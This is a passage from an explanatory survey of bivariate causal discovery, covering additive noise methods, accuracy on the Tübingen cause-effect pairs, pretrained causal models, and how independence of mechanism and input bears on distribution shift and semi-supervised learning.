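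Differentiable methods, which turn the search for a graph into a smooth optimisation problem, performed well under every violation except a change of scale. In that test, Yi and colleagues standardised each variable to mean 0 and variance 1, which leaves additive noise additive and the causal graph unchanged. The methods probably did worse there because they rely partly on the variances. In the linear simulations, every noise term has variance 1 and every coefficient has a size of at least 0.5, so variances tend to grow from causes to effects before standardisation.

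None of the eight violations makes the spread of the noise depend on the cause. One of them tests linear methods on nonlinear data and nonlinear methods on linear data, but the noise is additive in both cases. The good results therefore don't show that the methods would still work with the kind of noise that led RESIT to choose the wrong direction.

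## Results on real cause-effect pairs

Because simulations only cover mechanisms that somebody thought to simulate, Hoyer and colleagues also applied their regression and independence tests to three real data sets where the causal direction is hardly in doubt. The first records the duration of each eruption of the Old Faithful geyser and the wait until the next. The second gives the shell length of 500 abalone, a kind of shellfish, and the number of rings in the shell, which indicates age. The third is the German weather station data. The p-values are from tests of independence between the residuals and the predictor, so a low value counts against a model.

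| Cause and effect | Forward model | Backward model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of eruption, wait until the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Age of abalone, shell length | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Altitude, temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The backward model fails badly for every pair, but the forward model passes comfortably only for the geyser. The spread of abalone lengths depends on age, as Hoyer and colleagues point out, so the noise is only roughly additive. A test on all 4177 animals in the data set might have rejected the forward model too. For the weather stations, the forward model's p-value of 0.017 is just below the 2% threshold that Hoyer and colleagues used in their simulations. At that threshold both directions are rejected, so the method doesn't choose between them.

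Hoyer and colleagues also tested the geyser data after shifting it by one step, so that each wait was paired with the eruption that followed it. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵ for the model from wait to eruption and 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the model from eruption to wait, so they concluded that additive noise fits neither direction. Always choosing the direction with the larger p-value would have implied that an eruption determines the length of the wait before it.

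### The Tübingen pairs

Three examples are too few to estimate a success rate. Mooij and colleagues built a larger collection, the Tübingen pairs, starting from eight data sets in a 2008 competition. Their published version has 100 pairs from 37 sources, including the three examples above, and the collection has since grown to 108. Other pairs relate the cement in concrete to its strength, or the size of an apartment to its rent. Brogueira and Figueiredo call the collection the only widely accepted real data set for this task. Real data sets with many variables exist, but each has a single causal graph, so one can't use it to count how often a method is right.

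Intervening would be the best way to establish the true directions, but for many pairs the original system no longer exists or nobody could carry out the intervention. Mooij and colleagues instead chose pairs whose direction seemed clear from the meaning of the variables, and often supported this with an imagined intervention. For example, cloud seeding can make it rain at a weather station, but it won't change the station's longitude. The assigned directions are therefore expert judgements. Most are easy to accept, but a common cause is harder to rule out for the daily returns of two Hong Kong stocks. Mooij and colleagues acknowledge that common causes and selection may contribute to the dependence in some pairs.

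Many pairs are also near-duplicates. Seven relate the age of abalone to a measure of size or weight, and eight relate the latitude of a country's capital to life expectancy, for men and women in four periods. A method that gets one of these right will probably get the others right. Mooij and colleagues therefore give all pairs from one source equal weights that sum to one, so each abalone pair counts as 1/7, while the geyser pair counts as 1. By their count, the collection amounts to 37 independent pairs.

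The evaluation uses two measures. The first is accuracy under forced decisions, where a method must name a direction for every pair. Accuracy is the weighted share of correct answers, and a missing answer counts as wrong. The second is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which also takes the method's confidence into account. If high scores favour X as the cause and low scores favour Y, the AUC is the probability that a pair in which X is the cause scores higher than a pair in which Y is. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A method can have modest accuracy but a good AUC if its confidence is low on the pairs it gets wrong.

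### Additive noise on the first 95 pairs

In the 2016 journal version of their study, Mooij and colleagues used the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers. The original additive noise method, with Gaussian process regression and HSIC p-values, had an accuracy of 63 ± 10% and an AUC of 0.74 ± 0.05. It was one of the best methods overall, which somewhat surprised them because so much work had gone into improving on it.

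The result is still weak evidence. With 37 independent random guesses, accuracy has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so 63% is only 1.6 standard deviations above chance. Mooij and colleagues had also compared 37 methods, so one of them could do well by luck. After correcting for this, they estimated that an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to be significant. They concluded that collecting more pairs should come before developing more methods. Since then, many more methods have appeared, but only eight pairs have been added.

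Real measurements are often rounded to whole years or tenths of a degree, which hurt the entropy scores because they are sensitive to rounding. With one estimator that drops repeated values, the entropy version of the additive noise method performed worse than chance on the real pairs, though it had worked well in simulations. Another estimator returned minus infinity for both directions in most pairs, so its scores could not be used to choose a direction. The results of the HSIC versions hardly changed when Mooij and colleagues rounded the data further or added small amounts of noise. One entropy estimator was similarly robust, with an accuracy of 69 ± 10% and an AUC of 0.68 ± 0.06, which is not significantly different from the HSIC result.

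Two methods designed for noise-free relationships fared worse. Their accuracy fell to chance when Mooij and colleagues added noise a billion times smaller than the spread of the data. Noise that small can't have altered the mechanism in any relevant way, so the methods' earlier success must have come largely from how the numbers had been recorded.

### Pretrained models and other recent methods

The accuracy of the additive noise method has changed little. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (Daniušis, 2026) reports a weighted accuracy of 62.0% for the regress-and-test procedure on 99 pairs, and 52.5% if every pair counts equally. The same procedure is right every time on simulated pairs with additive noise. Huang and Zhou tried two versions of their likelihood comparison on 98 pairs and got 66.3% and 54.1%. They attribute the undecided pairs to near-linearity,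 because the correlation in those pairs averages 0.49. I think that figure is weak evidence, since a noisy curve can have the same correlation.

Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) compared 21 methods in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, including four versions of their own rate-distortion method. The additive noise method came sixteenth, with an accuracy of 60.4% and an AUC of 0.62. SLOPE, which selects the direction with the shorter total description of the data, had the highest accuracy at 73.3%. The best rate-distortion version reached 71.9% and had the highest AUC, 0.82. LCUBE, the spline method of Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela, was right on every pair in five simulated collections but on only 58.9% of the real pairs.

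The newest competing methods are pretrained causal discovery models, which are neural networks trained on many simulated data sets with known causal graphs. Given a new data set, such a network outputs a probability for every possible arrow, without fitting a regression or testing residuals. No identifiability theorem guarantees that its output is correct. The simulations act as a prior over mechanisms, much like the flat prior of Chalupka and colleagues, and the network may give wrong answers where real mechanisms differ from the simulated ones.

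Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, describe a model of this kind with about 139 million parameters. Besides the raw data, it receives 45 statistics for each pair of variables, such as correlations and measures of asymmetry. It relies heavily on these statistics. When they retrained it without them, its F₁ score for recovering arrows on 14 data sets with larger graphs fell from 0.531 to 0.169. This score combines missed and false arrows into a number between 0 and 1. FoundCause also estimates the probability that two variables share a hidden common cause, which would help in cases like the thermometer and the gas consumption. So far it does this poorly, with an F₁ score of 0.087 when Blöbaum and colleagues hid some of the variables in those 14 data sets.

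For the Tübingen pairs, they ran FoundCause ten times on each pair and chose the direction with the higher average probability. They compared it with other methods on 102 pairs:

| Type | Method | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | DirectLiNGAM | 49.0% | 49.8% |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | ICA-LiNGAM | 57.4% | 54.6% |
| Nonlinear, additive Gaussian noise | SCORE | 62.7% | 62.1% |
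| Specialised for pairs | RECI | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| Specialised for pairs | HECI | 60.3% | 68.9% |
| Specialised for pairs | SLOPPY | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| Pretrained | TabCausal | 65.7% | 61.0% |
| Pretrained | CDFM | 67.6% | 57.4% |
| Pretrained | FoundCause | 76.5% | 68.4% |

FoundCause leads clearly when all pairs count equally, but falls slightly behind SLOPPY and HECI when the pairs are weighted. Its mistakes are mostly on pairs with large weights, which come from sources that contribute few pairs. Part of its unweighted lead may therefore come from getting several very similar pairs right. The weighted figure seems the better guide to performance on a new problem.

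### The same method in different papers

Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, argues that accuracies from different papers are not comparable. To see the size of the problem, it helps to line up the weighted accuracies that recent papers give for the same methods:

| Method | Blöbaum and colleagues | Klippert and colleagues | Daniušis | Brogueira and Figueiredo | Stienstra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
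| Additive noise, regress and test | – | – | 62.0% | 60.4% | – |
| LOCI | – | 60.8% | 62.1% | 61.5% | – |
| RECI | 63.7% | – | 65.6% and 73.6% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| SLOPE | – | – | – | 73.3% | 77.2% |
| QCCD | – | 77.1% | 77.1% | 69.6% | – |
| ROCHE | – | 77.3% | – | 53.0% | – |
| FoundCause | 68.4% | 61.0% | – | – | – |

The figures for additive noise and LOCI agree well across papers. ROCHE, a location-scale method that allows for heavy-tailed noise, is near the top in one paper and close to chance in another, although both used the original code. Differences in preprocessing or the choice of pairs may explain this. RECI fits a regression in each direction and chooses the direction with the smaller error. For its two scores from Daniušis, only the type of curve fitted differs.

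Stienstra lists several other reasons for such gaps. Papers use between 95 and 108 of the pairs, and not all weight them the same way. Some choose a model after seeing its benchmark results, and some let a method skip difficult pairs. SLOPE's published accuracy of 82.4% is an example of this last practice. Stienstra obtained 81.7% from the original output by leaving out the pairs on which SLOPE abstained, but only 77.2% when the original code had to give a direction for every pair.

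Stienstra addressed this by running several methods under the same rules, with official weights, no tuning and a decision on every pair. The comparison includes no additive noise method. Its deliberately crude baseline sorts one variable by the other, takes the differences between neighbouring values and measures their size after compression with a standard file compressor. The baseline scored 74.7% on 102 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.2% to 84.7%.

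On the 100 pairs that come with SLOPE's code, the baseline got 67 right and SLOPE got 73, with all pairs weighted equally. Exactly one of the two methods was right on 34 pairs, and SLOPE was right on 20 of those. McNemar's test, which uses only those 34 pairs, gives p = 0.39. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, SLOPE would have had to be right on at least 24 of the 34, a lead of 14 pairs. Most gaps between neighbouring methods in these tables are much smaller than that.

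Even this calculation treats the pairs as independent. If the benchmark is as informative as about 37 independent pairs, a method with a true accuracy of 65% could easily score between 50% and 80%. A ranking can separate the best methods from the worst, but the order of the methods in between is mostly due to chance.

### Clues that have nothing to do with the mechanism

A method can also score well for reasons its designers did not intend. Stienstra tested the compression baseline on noise-free invertible functions, where it should have favored neither direction. It chose the correct direction 78% of the time for one S-shaped function and never for a cubic, because of how rounding interacted with the curve. Replacing the values in the real pairs with their ranks, which removes the shapes of the two marginal distributions, lowered its score by 16 percentage points.

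Those shapes seem informative in the Tübingen pairs generally. Brogueira and Figueiredo note that the causes are more often discrete than the effects, as expected when so many causes are ages or times of day. Daniušis included a control based only on how closely each variable's values cluster, ignoring the relationship between the variables. Its accuracy was at least 92% on five simulated collections and 26.3% on the real pairs. Reversing all its answers on the real pairs would have given 73.7%, higher than the unweighted accuracy of most of the real methods, but the simulation results gave no reason to reverse them.

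A location-scale method called GRCI came first in the comparison by Daniušis, with a weighted accuracy of 81.6%. But Brogueira and Figueiredo advise treating GRCI's results with caution because, they say, it requires training on the benchmark itself.

### Additive noise as a description of real mechanisms

A method that is forced to choose a direction can be right even when neither direction fits, so an accuracy of about 60% doesn't mean that 60% of real mechanisms have additive noise. Wrong answers can also occur when the noise is additive, because of a small sample, a nearly linear function or a hidden common cause. Still, the real pairs must involve conditions that the simulations left out, since the method never fails on simulated additive noise but does only slightly better than chance on real pairs.

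A physical experiment gives more direct evidence that additivity is one of them. Klippert and colleagues used 10,000 measurements from the Light Tunnel, a laboratory device with light sources, polarisers and sensors. The device has 20 variables linked by 39 known causal arrows, and they counted how many arrows each method's causal order got backwards. The regress-and-test procedure for additive noise, with TabPFN as the regression method, got 38 of the 39 backwards, whereas a random order would get about half backwards. LOSCAR, which also uses TabPFN but lets the spread of the noise vary, got 12 backwards.

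This fits the simulations in which varying spread made the additive noise method choose the wrong direction almost every time. But a more flexible noise model does not guarantee success. HOST, which also allows the spread to vary but assumes Gaussian noise, got all 39 backwards. FoundCause got none backwards and CDFM got one. Klippert and colleagues caution that FoundCause and CDFM are hard to compare with the other methods, because the processes in the tunnel are known and the training simulations may have resembled those processes.

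On the Tübingen pairs, LOSCAR's weighted accuracy was 71.7%, while that of LOCI, which allows for the same kind of noise, was about 61%. Additive noise is probably an approximation that is good enough for some pairs, such as the geyser, and misleading for others. The independence test on the forward residuals gives some indication of whether the approximation suits a given pair, but this information goes unused when a decision is forced.

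These scores measure only whether a method picks the right causal direction. A method that picks altitude as the cause gets full credit for the weather stations even if its fitted function is poor or its noise distribution is wrong. The benchmark also treats each Tübingen pair as one sample from one distribution, so it does not test whether a function and noise distribution fitted in Germany would give the right temperatures in Switzerland, where the altitudes are different. Testing that would require data from both distributions and some knowledge of which part of the system had changed.

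## Which conditional carries over when one part of the system changes

A model of temperature given altitude that was fitted in Germany also works in Switzerland if the countries differ in their altitudes but not in how altitude affects temperature. This is a reasonable default if we assume independence of mechanism and input. Schölkopf and colleagues define this to mean that, for a cause C and effect E, the mechanism P(E|C) contains no information about the input distribution P(C), and vice versa. They add that a change in the mechanism gives no reason to expect a simultaneous change in P(C). The assumption applies to the two distributions, and the variables C and E are still dependent because C causes E.

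### No shared information and no joint change

The definition combines two claims, and one can hold without the other. "No shared information" is a claim about a single pair of distributions, an assumption that Janzing and Steudel expressed through Kolmogorov complexity. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) explains that independence in this sense can mean that the encoding of one distribution doesn't help compress the other.

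"No joint change" is a claim about many pairs of distributions, for instance from different hospitals or years. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, give it a statistical form. Let α describe how the cause arises in one environment, and let β describe the mechanism there. They treat each environment's parameters as a separate random draw, with

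P(α, β) = P(α)P(β)

Knowing a hospital's α is then no help in guessing its β.

If an engineer designs a heating system for a cold climate, the system's response to outdoor temperature contains information about P(C), the distribution of outdoor temperatures. P(C) can still change alone, because a mild winter doesn't change how the system responds to a given temperature. Conversely, two distributions that share no information can change together, as when a hospital moves to a new building and gets different patients and different equipment on the same day.

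Carrying a conditional over to a new population requires the assumption of no joint change, meaning that the mechanism stays the same when the distribution of its input changes. The argument for inferring causes from a one-way fit relied instead on no shared information, as does the prediction about unlabelled data that researchers have used to test the assumption. Evidence for one claim therefore supports the other only indirectly. *Causal Inference* (2025) derives the principle from independent noise and from autonomy, and explains it as no joint change.

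Both claims are more plausible for physics than for people. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) treat a question as the cause of its answer and point out that a teacher may adjust the questions to the students. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic transcripts. The basic splicing machinery may be stable across species whose genomes differ. According to *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, several studies of gene perturbation similarly model a perturbation as a change in the distribution of the causal variables and keep all the mechanisms fixed.

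### When only the cause distribution changes

Suppose that P(C) changes to P′(C) and the mechanism stays the same. Then

P′(E|C) = P(E|C)

and the old causal conditional is still correct. The anticausal conditional has to be recomputed by Bayes' rule:

p′(c|e) = p(e|c) p′(c) / p′(e)

where p′(e) is the integral of p(e|c) p′(c) over all values of c. Dividing this by the same formula for the old distribution gives

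p′(c|e) / p(c|e) = (p′(c)/p(c)) · (p(e)/p′(e))

For a given effect e, the last factor is constant, so the anticausal conditional at e stays unchanged only if p′(c)/p(c) is the same for every cause c that could have produced e.

For example, let C be uniform on [−2, 2], let N be uniform on [−1, 1], and let E = C + N. If E = 0, C lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value is 0. Suppose C is then restricted to [0, 2] while the mechanism stays the same. If E = 0, C now lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value is 0.5. The conditional in the causal direction, E given C, does not change for the values of C that remain. At C = 1, for instance, E is uniform on [0, 2] both before and after the restriction.

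| Value of E | Expected C before | Expected C after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two columns agree for E ≥ 1. Effects that large can only come from causes between 0 and 2, and the restriction doubled all their densities. For smaller effects, the old predictor still averages over negative causes that no longer occur. Its mean squared error in the new population is 1/4, compared with 1/6 for the recomputed predictor.

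Schölkopf and colleagues use a similar uniform example to argue that, even to predict the cause, one should generally model P(E|C) first and then apply Bayes' rule. The shape of the backward regression depends heavily on P(C), so it has to be worked out again whenever P(C) changes.

In classification, such a change can have a large effect. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it. If 1% of those tested have the disease, a person who tests positive has a 15% chance of having it. If 10% have the disease and the test's error rates stay the same, the chance is 67%.

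In machine learning, covariate shift means that the distribution of the inputs changes but the conditional of the output given the inputs does not. Prior shift, also called target shift, means that the distribution of the output changes but the conditional of the inputs given the output does not. If only P(C) changes, someone who predicts effects from causes faces covariate shift, and someone who predicts causes from effects faces prior shift.

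### Why a fitted predictor may still need adapting

*Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* lists no further assumption for covariate shift in the causal direction. A year later, Schölkopf and colleagues warned that the prediction rule may need to change even though P(E|C) does not. With finite data, a learning method may prefer a simple function that fits well where the training causes were common but poorly where the new causes are common.

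Suppose the mechanism stays fixed at φ(c) = c² while the distribution of causes changes, and we fit a straight line. If C is uniform on [0, 2], the best line is 2c − 2/3. If the new causes are uniform on [1, 2], the best line is 3c − 13/6. On the new causes, the first line's mean squared distance from the true curve is 4/45, which is 16 times that of the second.

A standard remedy is to weight each training point by p′(c)/p(c) when fitting, so that the training sample resembles the new population. von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, describe how to estimate these weights from unlabelled inputs alone. Here the weight is 2 for training points with c above 1 and 0 for the rest, and the weighted fit gives the second line. With enough data, a parabola can be fitted without the weights. No weights can help if the new causes lie outside the range of the old ones, because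 the training data contain no information about the mechanism there.

### When the observed conditional changes with the cause

A hidden common cause can make P(E|C) change even if the assignment that generates E does not. Let U, N₁ and N₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables, with U unobserved, and let

C = a + U + N₁

E = C + U + N₂

Among cases with C = c, the mean of U is (c − a)/2, so the mean of E is 3c/2 − a/2. If a rises from 0 to 2, the regression line drops by 1, so a prediction carried over from the old population would be too high by 1 at every value of C.

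Karlsson and Krijthe use this to test for a hidden common cause. Across many environments, the intercept −a/2 falls as the cause's average a rises, whereas without U the two would be unrelated. Their algorithm fits both regressions in every environment and tests whether the fitted parameters depend on each other, without needing data from a randomised experiment. A positive result could also come from a badly specified regression, or from a cause distribution and a mechanism that really do change together.

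The covariate shift assumption can also fail because the input is an effect of the target. Suppose illness and smog both cause coughing. A cough is then weaker evidence of illness in a smoggy city than in a clean one, so P(illness|cough) differs between the two cities even if the illness is equally common in both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that when an outside influence shifts the inputs, assuming covariate shift amounts to treating those inputs as causes of the target.

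Sample selection causes problems whether we predict the effect from the cause or the cause from the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues credit Storkey with describing situations where both P(C) and P(E|C) change, for example because a data set includes only samples with a certain value of a common effect.

### The cases

The 2011 working paper and the 2012 paper cover the possible combinations of prediction task, change and new data. The table below restates them in terms of cause and effect. In the third column, "causes" and "effects" mean unpaired values, while "pairs" means both variables are available for each new case. A distribution is indecomposable if it is not the distribution of a sum of two independent, non-constant variables.

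| Predicted | What changed | New data | Assumptions beyond independence | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E from C | P(C) | causes | none | keep P(E\|C) |
| E from C | nothing | causes | none | none, since more causes don't help |
| E from C | P(C) or the noise | effects | additive noise, and a way to tell which part changed | keep P(E\|C) if P(C) changed; otherwise find the new noise by deconvolution |
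| E from C | nothing | effects | additive noise, and only one way to split P(E) into two independent terms | identify the noise distribution from the split, then fit φ |
| C from E | P(C) | causes | none | Bayes' rule with P(E\|C) and P′(C) |
| C from E | nothing | effects | a link between P(E) and P(C\|E), such as one cause per cluster | semi-supervised learning |
| C from E | P(C) or the noise | effects | Gaussian additive noise, invertible φ and indecomposable φ(C) are sufficient | find P′(C) or the new noise, then apply Bayes' rule |
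| either | the noise, and possibly P(C) | pairs | additive noise, same φ | fit one φ with independent residuals in each data set; Bayes' rule to predict C |
| either | φ | pairs | additive noise, same P(C) and noise distribution | fit the new φ and reuse the old noise; Bayes' rule to predict C |

When P(C) has changed and new causes are available, we can predict in either direction without an extra assumption, because we can estimate P′(C) directly from the new sample. Prediction is harder when something has changed and only effects are available, because we then have to infer what changed using only P′(E). Whether φ is invertible matters only when we need to recover P′(C) from P′(E).

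Schölkopf and colleagues were less sure about some cases than a table suggests. The working paper gives Gaussian noise and indecomposability as one sufficient set of assumptions for predicting effects when only new effects are available. The 2012 version replaces these assumptions with "not clear".

### Semi-generative modelling

Many prediction tasks have both causes and effects of the target among their inputs. A doctor may want to predict a disease Y from risk factors such as smoking, C, and symptoms such as coughing, E. von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that C affects Y, that Y affects E, and that populations differ only in P(C). Then

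P(C, Y, E) = P(C) P(Y|C) P(E|Y)

and dividing by P(C, E) gives

P(Y|C, E) = P(Y|C) P(E|Y) / Σ P(y|C) P(E|y)

where the sum runs over all values y of the target. P(C) has cancelled, so this conditional carries over to a new population although some of the inputs are effects.

Their model describes P(Y, E|C) and leaves P(C) out. They call it semi-generative because it lies between a model of all the variables and a model of Y alone. Leaving out P(C) lets one fit the model to both populations at once. For cases without a diagnosis, one sums over the possible diagnoses:

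P(E|C) = Σ P(y|C) P(E|y)

Suppose the labelled data show that 80% of people with the disease cough and 20% of people without it do. If 32% of smokers in the new population cough, then 20% of them have the disease, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This gives us P(Y|C) for smokers without any new diagnoses. In practice, the method estimates all the parameters together by maximising a weighted average of the log-likelihoods of the labelled and unlabelled cases.

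In simulated classification tasks, the unlabelled cases cut the error rate by up to about 4 percentage points, and by about 30% in relative terms on an easier task. On a simulated lung cancer data set with eight labelled cases, 256 unlabelled ones reduced the error from 23.2% to 20.8%.

The results on real measurements of proteins in single cells were mixed. On the easier of two data sets, the method did best with four labelled cells, but with 16 it did worse than even a linear regression that ignored the causal structure. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that the variables' common cause hurt the results, since another protein influences several of them. They also expect the method to be less useful for regression than for classification, because many values of a continuous target may fit the same C and E equally well.

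### Testing the assumption with unlabelled data

Semi-supervised learning uses a small set of labelled cases and many unlabelled inputs from the same distribution. If the inputs are causes and share no information with the mechanism, a better estimate of P(C) can't improve the estimate of P(E|C). If the inputs are effects, P(E) and P(C|E) both derive from P(C) and P(E|C), so extra inputs may help. For instance, if handwritten digits form ten clusters, unlabelled images show where the clusters are, and a few labels then suffice to name them. (The writer's intention causes the image, so recognising digits means predicting a cause.)

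Schölkopf and colleagues checked this prediction against three published comparisons. They labeled each data set "causal", "anticausal or confounded", or "unclear". A data set counted as "anticausal or confounded" if at least one input was an effect of the target or shared a hidden cause with it.

The first comparison used eight benchmark data sets, only one of which was causal. Semi-supervised methods didn't significantly improve accuracy on the causal one, but they helped on most of the others. However, these methods were not extensions of the ordinary classifiers they were compared with, and they had access to the test inputs, which might help regardless of the causal direction.

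The second comparison avoids both problems. It tested each of six classifiers against a version of itself extended with self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own predictions on unlabelled cases. Across 26 data sets from the public UCI repository, self-training helped on several anticausal or confounded sets but did not significantly improve results on the three causal ones.

The third comparison used regression on 31 data sets. Unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven anticausal sets, with p = 0.0156 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with seven data sets, equal to the probability that seven fair coins all land the same way (2/2⁷). On the nine causal sets, p was 0.6523.

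This evidence is encouraging but weak. A significant result in only one of the two groups does not establish that the groups differ, and nine data sets are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The sorting was also subjective, because Schölkopf and colleagues counted a data set as causal if they believed that the dependence came mainly from the inputs causing the target, though they sorted at least the regression data before the analysis.

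Jin and colleagues made the missing comparison between causal and anticausal cases, using published results on language tasks. Semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 0.04 points in 55 causal cases and 1.70 points in 50 anticausal ones, a significant difference (p = 0.011). However, the standard deviation among the causal cases was 4.23 points, so unlabelled data evidently improved or worsened performance considerably in some of them, even though the average change was close to zero. They acknowledge that selection bias and uneven research effort may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

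They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added noise to either the English or the encrypted text, which made that text the effect. Models that predicted the cause from the effect (anticausal models) gained 38 points on BLEU, a measure of agreement with a reference text, while models that predicted the effect from the cause gained 2 to 4. The anticausal models started about 10 points lower, but that is too little to explain the difference in gains.

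For translation, they tested the no-shared-information claim more directly by compressing texts with neural networks. In five of six collections, encoding the original first and then the translation given the original took fewer bits than the reverse order. For English originals with Spanish translations, it took 2080 kilobits, compared with 2427 in the reverse order. Coin flips would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time.

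Jin and colleagues' evidence on changing populations is harder to interpret. Adapting a model with some labelled data from the new domain improved it by 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). They count this in favour of the principle. But if the mechanism carries over, an unadapted model should already do fairly well, so it isn't obvious that independence predicts a larger gain from adaptation.

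### Newer theory and simulations

Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, simulated seven causal graphs, with 40 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled cases in each data set. When all the inputs were causes, seven existing methods changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.2 percentage points, whereas labelling all the data would have added 4.8. When all the inputs were effects, the best method gained 3.3 of a possible 9.0 points, but several gained almost nothing and one lost about 20. Their own method, which models each mechanism separately, did much better when the inputs included both causes and effects. In the structure that semi-generative modelling assumes, it gained 16.2 of a possible 22.2 points. The simulated mechanisms are independent by construction, so the results test the reasoning but not whether real mechanisms are independent.

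Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, give a short proof for the causal direction. Let θ be the parameters of P(C) and ψ those of the mechanism, and suppose that our prior beliefs about them are independent, p(θ, ψ) = p(θ)p(ψ). The probability of the data is a product of one factor for all the causes, which contains only θ, and one for the effects given their causes, which contains only ψ. The updated beliefs are then

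p(θ | all causes) · p(ψ | labelled pairs)

and unlabelled causes appear only in the first factor.

If the prior links the two, unlabelled causes can change our beliefs about the mechanism, but only through what they reveal about θ. Geiger and Kern illustrate this with E = C + N, where θ is the mean of C and ψ the mean of N. Both have prior mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.75. After infinitely many causes with mean 1, the expected value of ψ rises from 0 to 0.75 without any observed effects. When Geiger and Kern generated θ and ψ independently but kept the correlated prior, that prior slowed learning, and adding more unlabelled causes slowed it further.

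They also explain why unlabelled causes may be useful even if the mechanism is independent. Extra causes show where a predictor needs to be accurate, which matters for the same reason as in the example of the straight line and the parabola. They can also help a neural network learn a better representation of complicated inputs such as speech. A small gain on a causal task therefore doesn't refute the independence assumption.

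Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning*, calculate how fast the excess prediction error shrinks with m labelled cases from the old population and n unlabelled inputs from the new one. They assume that the cause takes finitely many values and that the distributions belong to known parametric families. When predicting the effect, the error falls like k/m if the mechanism is unchanged, where k is the number of possible causes, and n plays no role. If the mechanism has changed, the error doesn't go to zero however large m and n are. When predicting one of k causes after a change in P(C) alone, the error falls roughly like

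1/n + k/(n + m)

The first term comes from learning the new cause distribution, which can be learned only from the new inputs. The second comes from learning the mechanism, using both samples.

Wu and colleagues find that unlabelled effects can be enough to predict causes even when both P(C) and the mechanism have changed. The distribution of the effects must then determine all the parameters, which they call a strong condition. It holds for mixtures of Gaussian distributions, except that one can't tell which component belongs to which cause, but it fails for a test with two possible results. If 13.5% of results are positive, the disease may affect 10% of people and the test may work as described earlier, or the test may be useless and positive for 13.5% of both sick and healthy people. Old labelled data can rule out the second explanation only if the mechanism has stayed the same.

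## Recovering a changed cause distribution from effects alone

Suppose a hospital knows from old records how a test behaves in sick and healthy people. It then receives a new group of patients, among whom the illness may be more or less common, and it has their test results but no diagnoses. In general terms, we know the mechanism P(E|C), only P(C) has changed, and we have a sample of new effects. We want the new anticausal conditional P′(C|E). Bayes' rule gives it once we know P′(C), so the task is to solve

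p′(e) = ∫ p(e|c) p′(c) dc

for p′(c). We can estimate the left-hand side from the new effects and p(e|c) from the old data.

### Two causes and two effects

Let C = 1 mean that a person is ill and E = 1 that the test is positive, with P(E=1|C=0) = 0.1 and P(E=1|C=1) = 0.8. If a share q of the new patients is ill, then

P′(E=1) = 0.1(1 − q) + 0.8q = 0.1 + 0.7q

If 45% of the new patients test positive, then q = 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. Suppose 20% of the old patients were ill. Then 24% of the old group tested positive, and the probability of illness after a positive result was 0.16/0.24 = 0.67. In the new group, it is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89. The probability of illness after a negative result rises from 0.05 in the old group to 0.18 in the new one.

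Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies sampling error. With 100 new patients, the share of positive results has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the standard error of q is about 7 points. If the two probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5 instead, we would divide by 0.1, and the standard error of q would be about 50 points. If they were equal, every value of q would fit the results equally well.

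### Injective conditionals

Recovering P′(C) from effects alone requires P(E|C) to be injective, meaning that different cause distributions always give different effect distributions. Schölkopf and colleagues give a simple test for variables with finitely many values. In this case, P(E|C) is a matrix in which each column lists the probabilities of the effect's values given one value of the cause. Multiplying this matrix by the vector of cause probabilities gives the effect probabilities. P(E|C) is injective if and only if the matrix has full rank, meaning here that no column is a weighted sum of the others. This requires the effect to have at least as many possible values as the cause.

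For example, the population could include a third group of people with a mild illness, who test positive with probability 0.45. If 45% of the new patients test positive, all of them may be mildly ill, or half may be healthy and half seriously ill, and a larger sample of test results would not distinguish these two cases.

Without injectivity, we cannot determine P′(C|E) either. If two cause distributions give the same p′(e) but different values of p′(c), Bayes' rule gives different probabilities for c given any effect that c can produce. We would need more information about P′(C), for instance that nobody in the new group is mildly ill.

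If the effect is something like an image, the matrix would have far too many rows. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe black box shift estimation, which avoids this by running an existing classifier on the images and treating the predicted class as the effect. The method works even if the classifier is often wrong, as long as its confusion matrix, which records how often each true class occurs together with each prediction, is invertible. Solving a linear system then gives the weight P′(C=k)/P(C=k) for each class k. In the hospital example, with the test as the classifier, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for healthy people and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for ill people.

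With n old labelled cases, m new unlabelled ones and k classes, the squared error of the estimated weights w is at most a constant times

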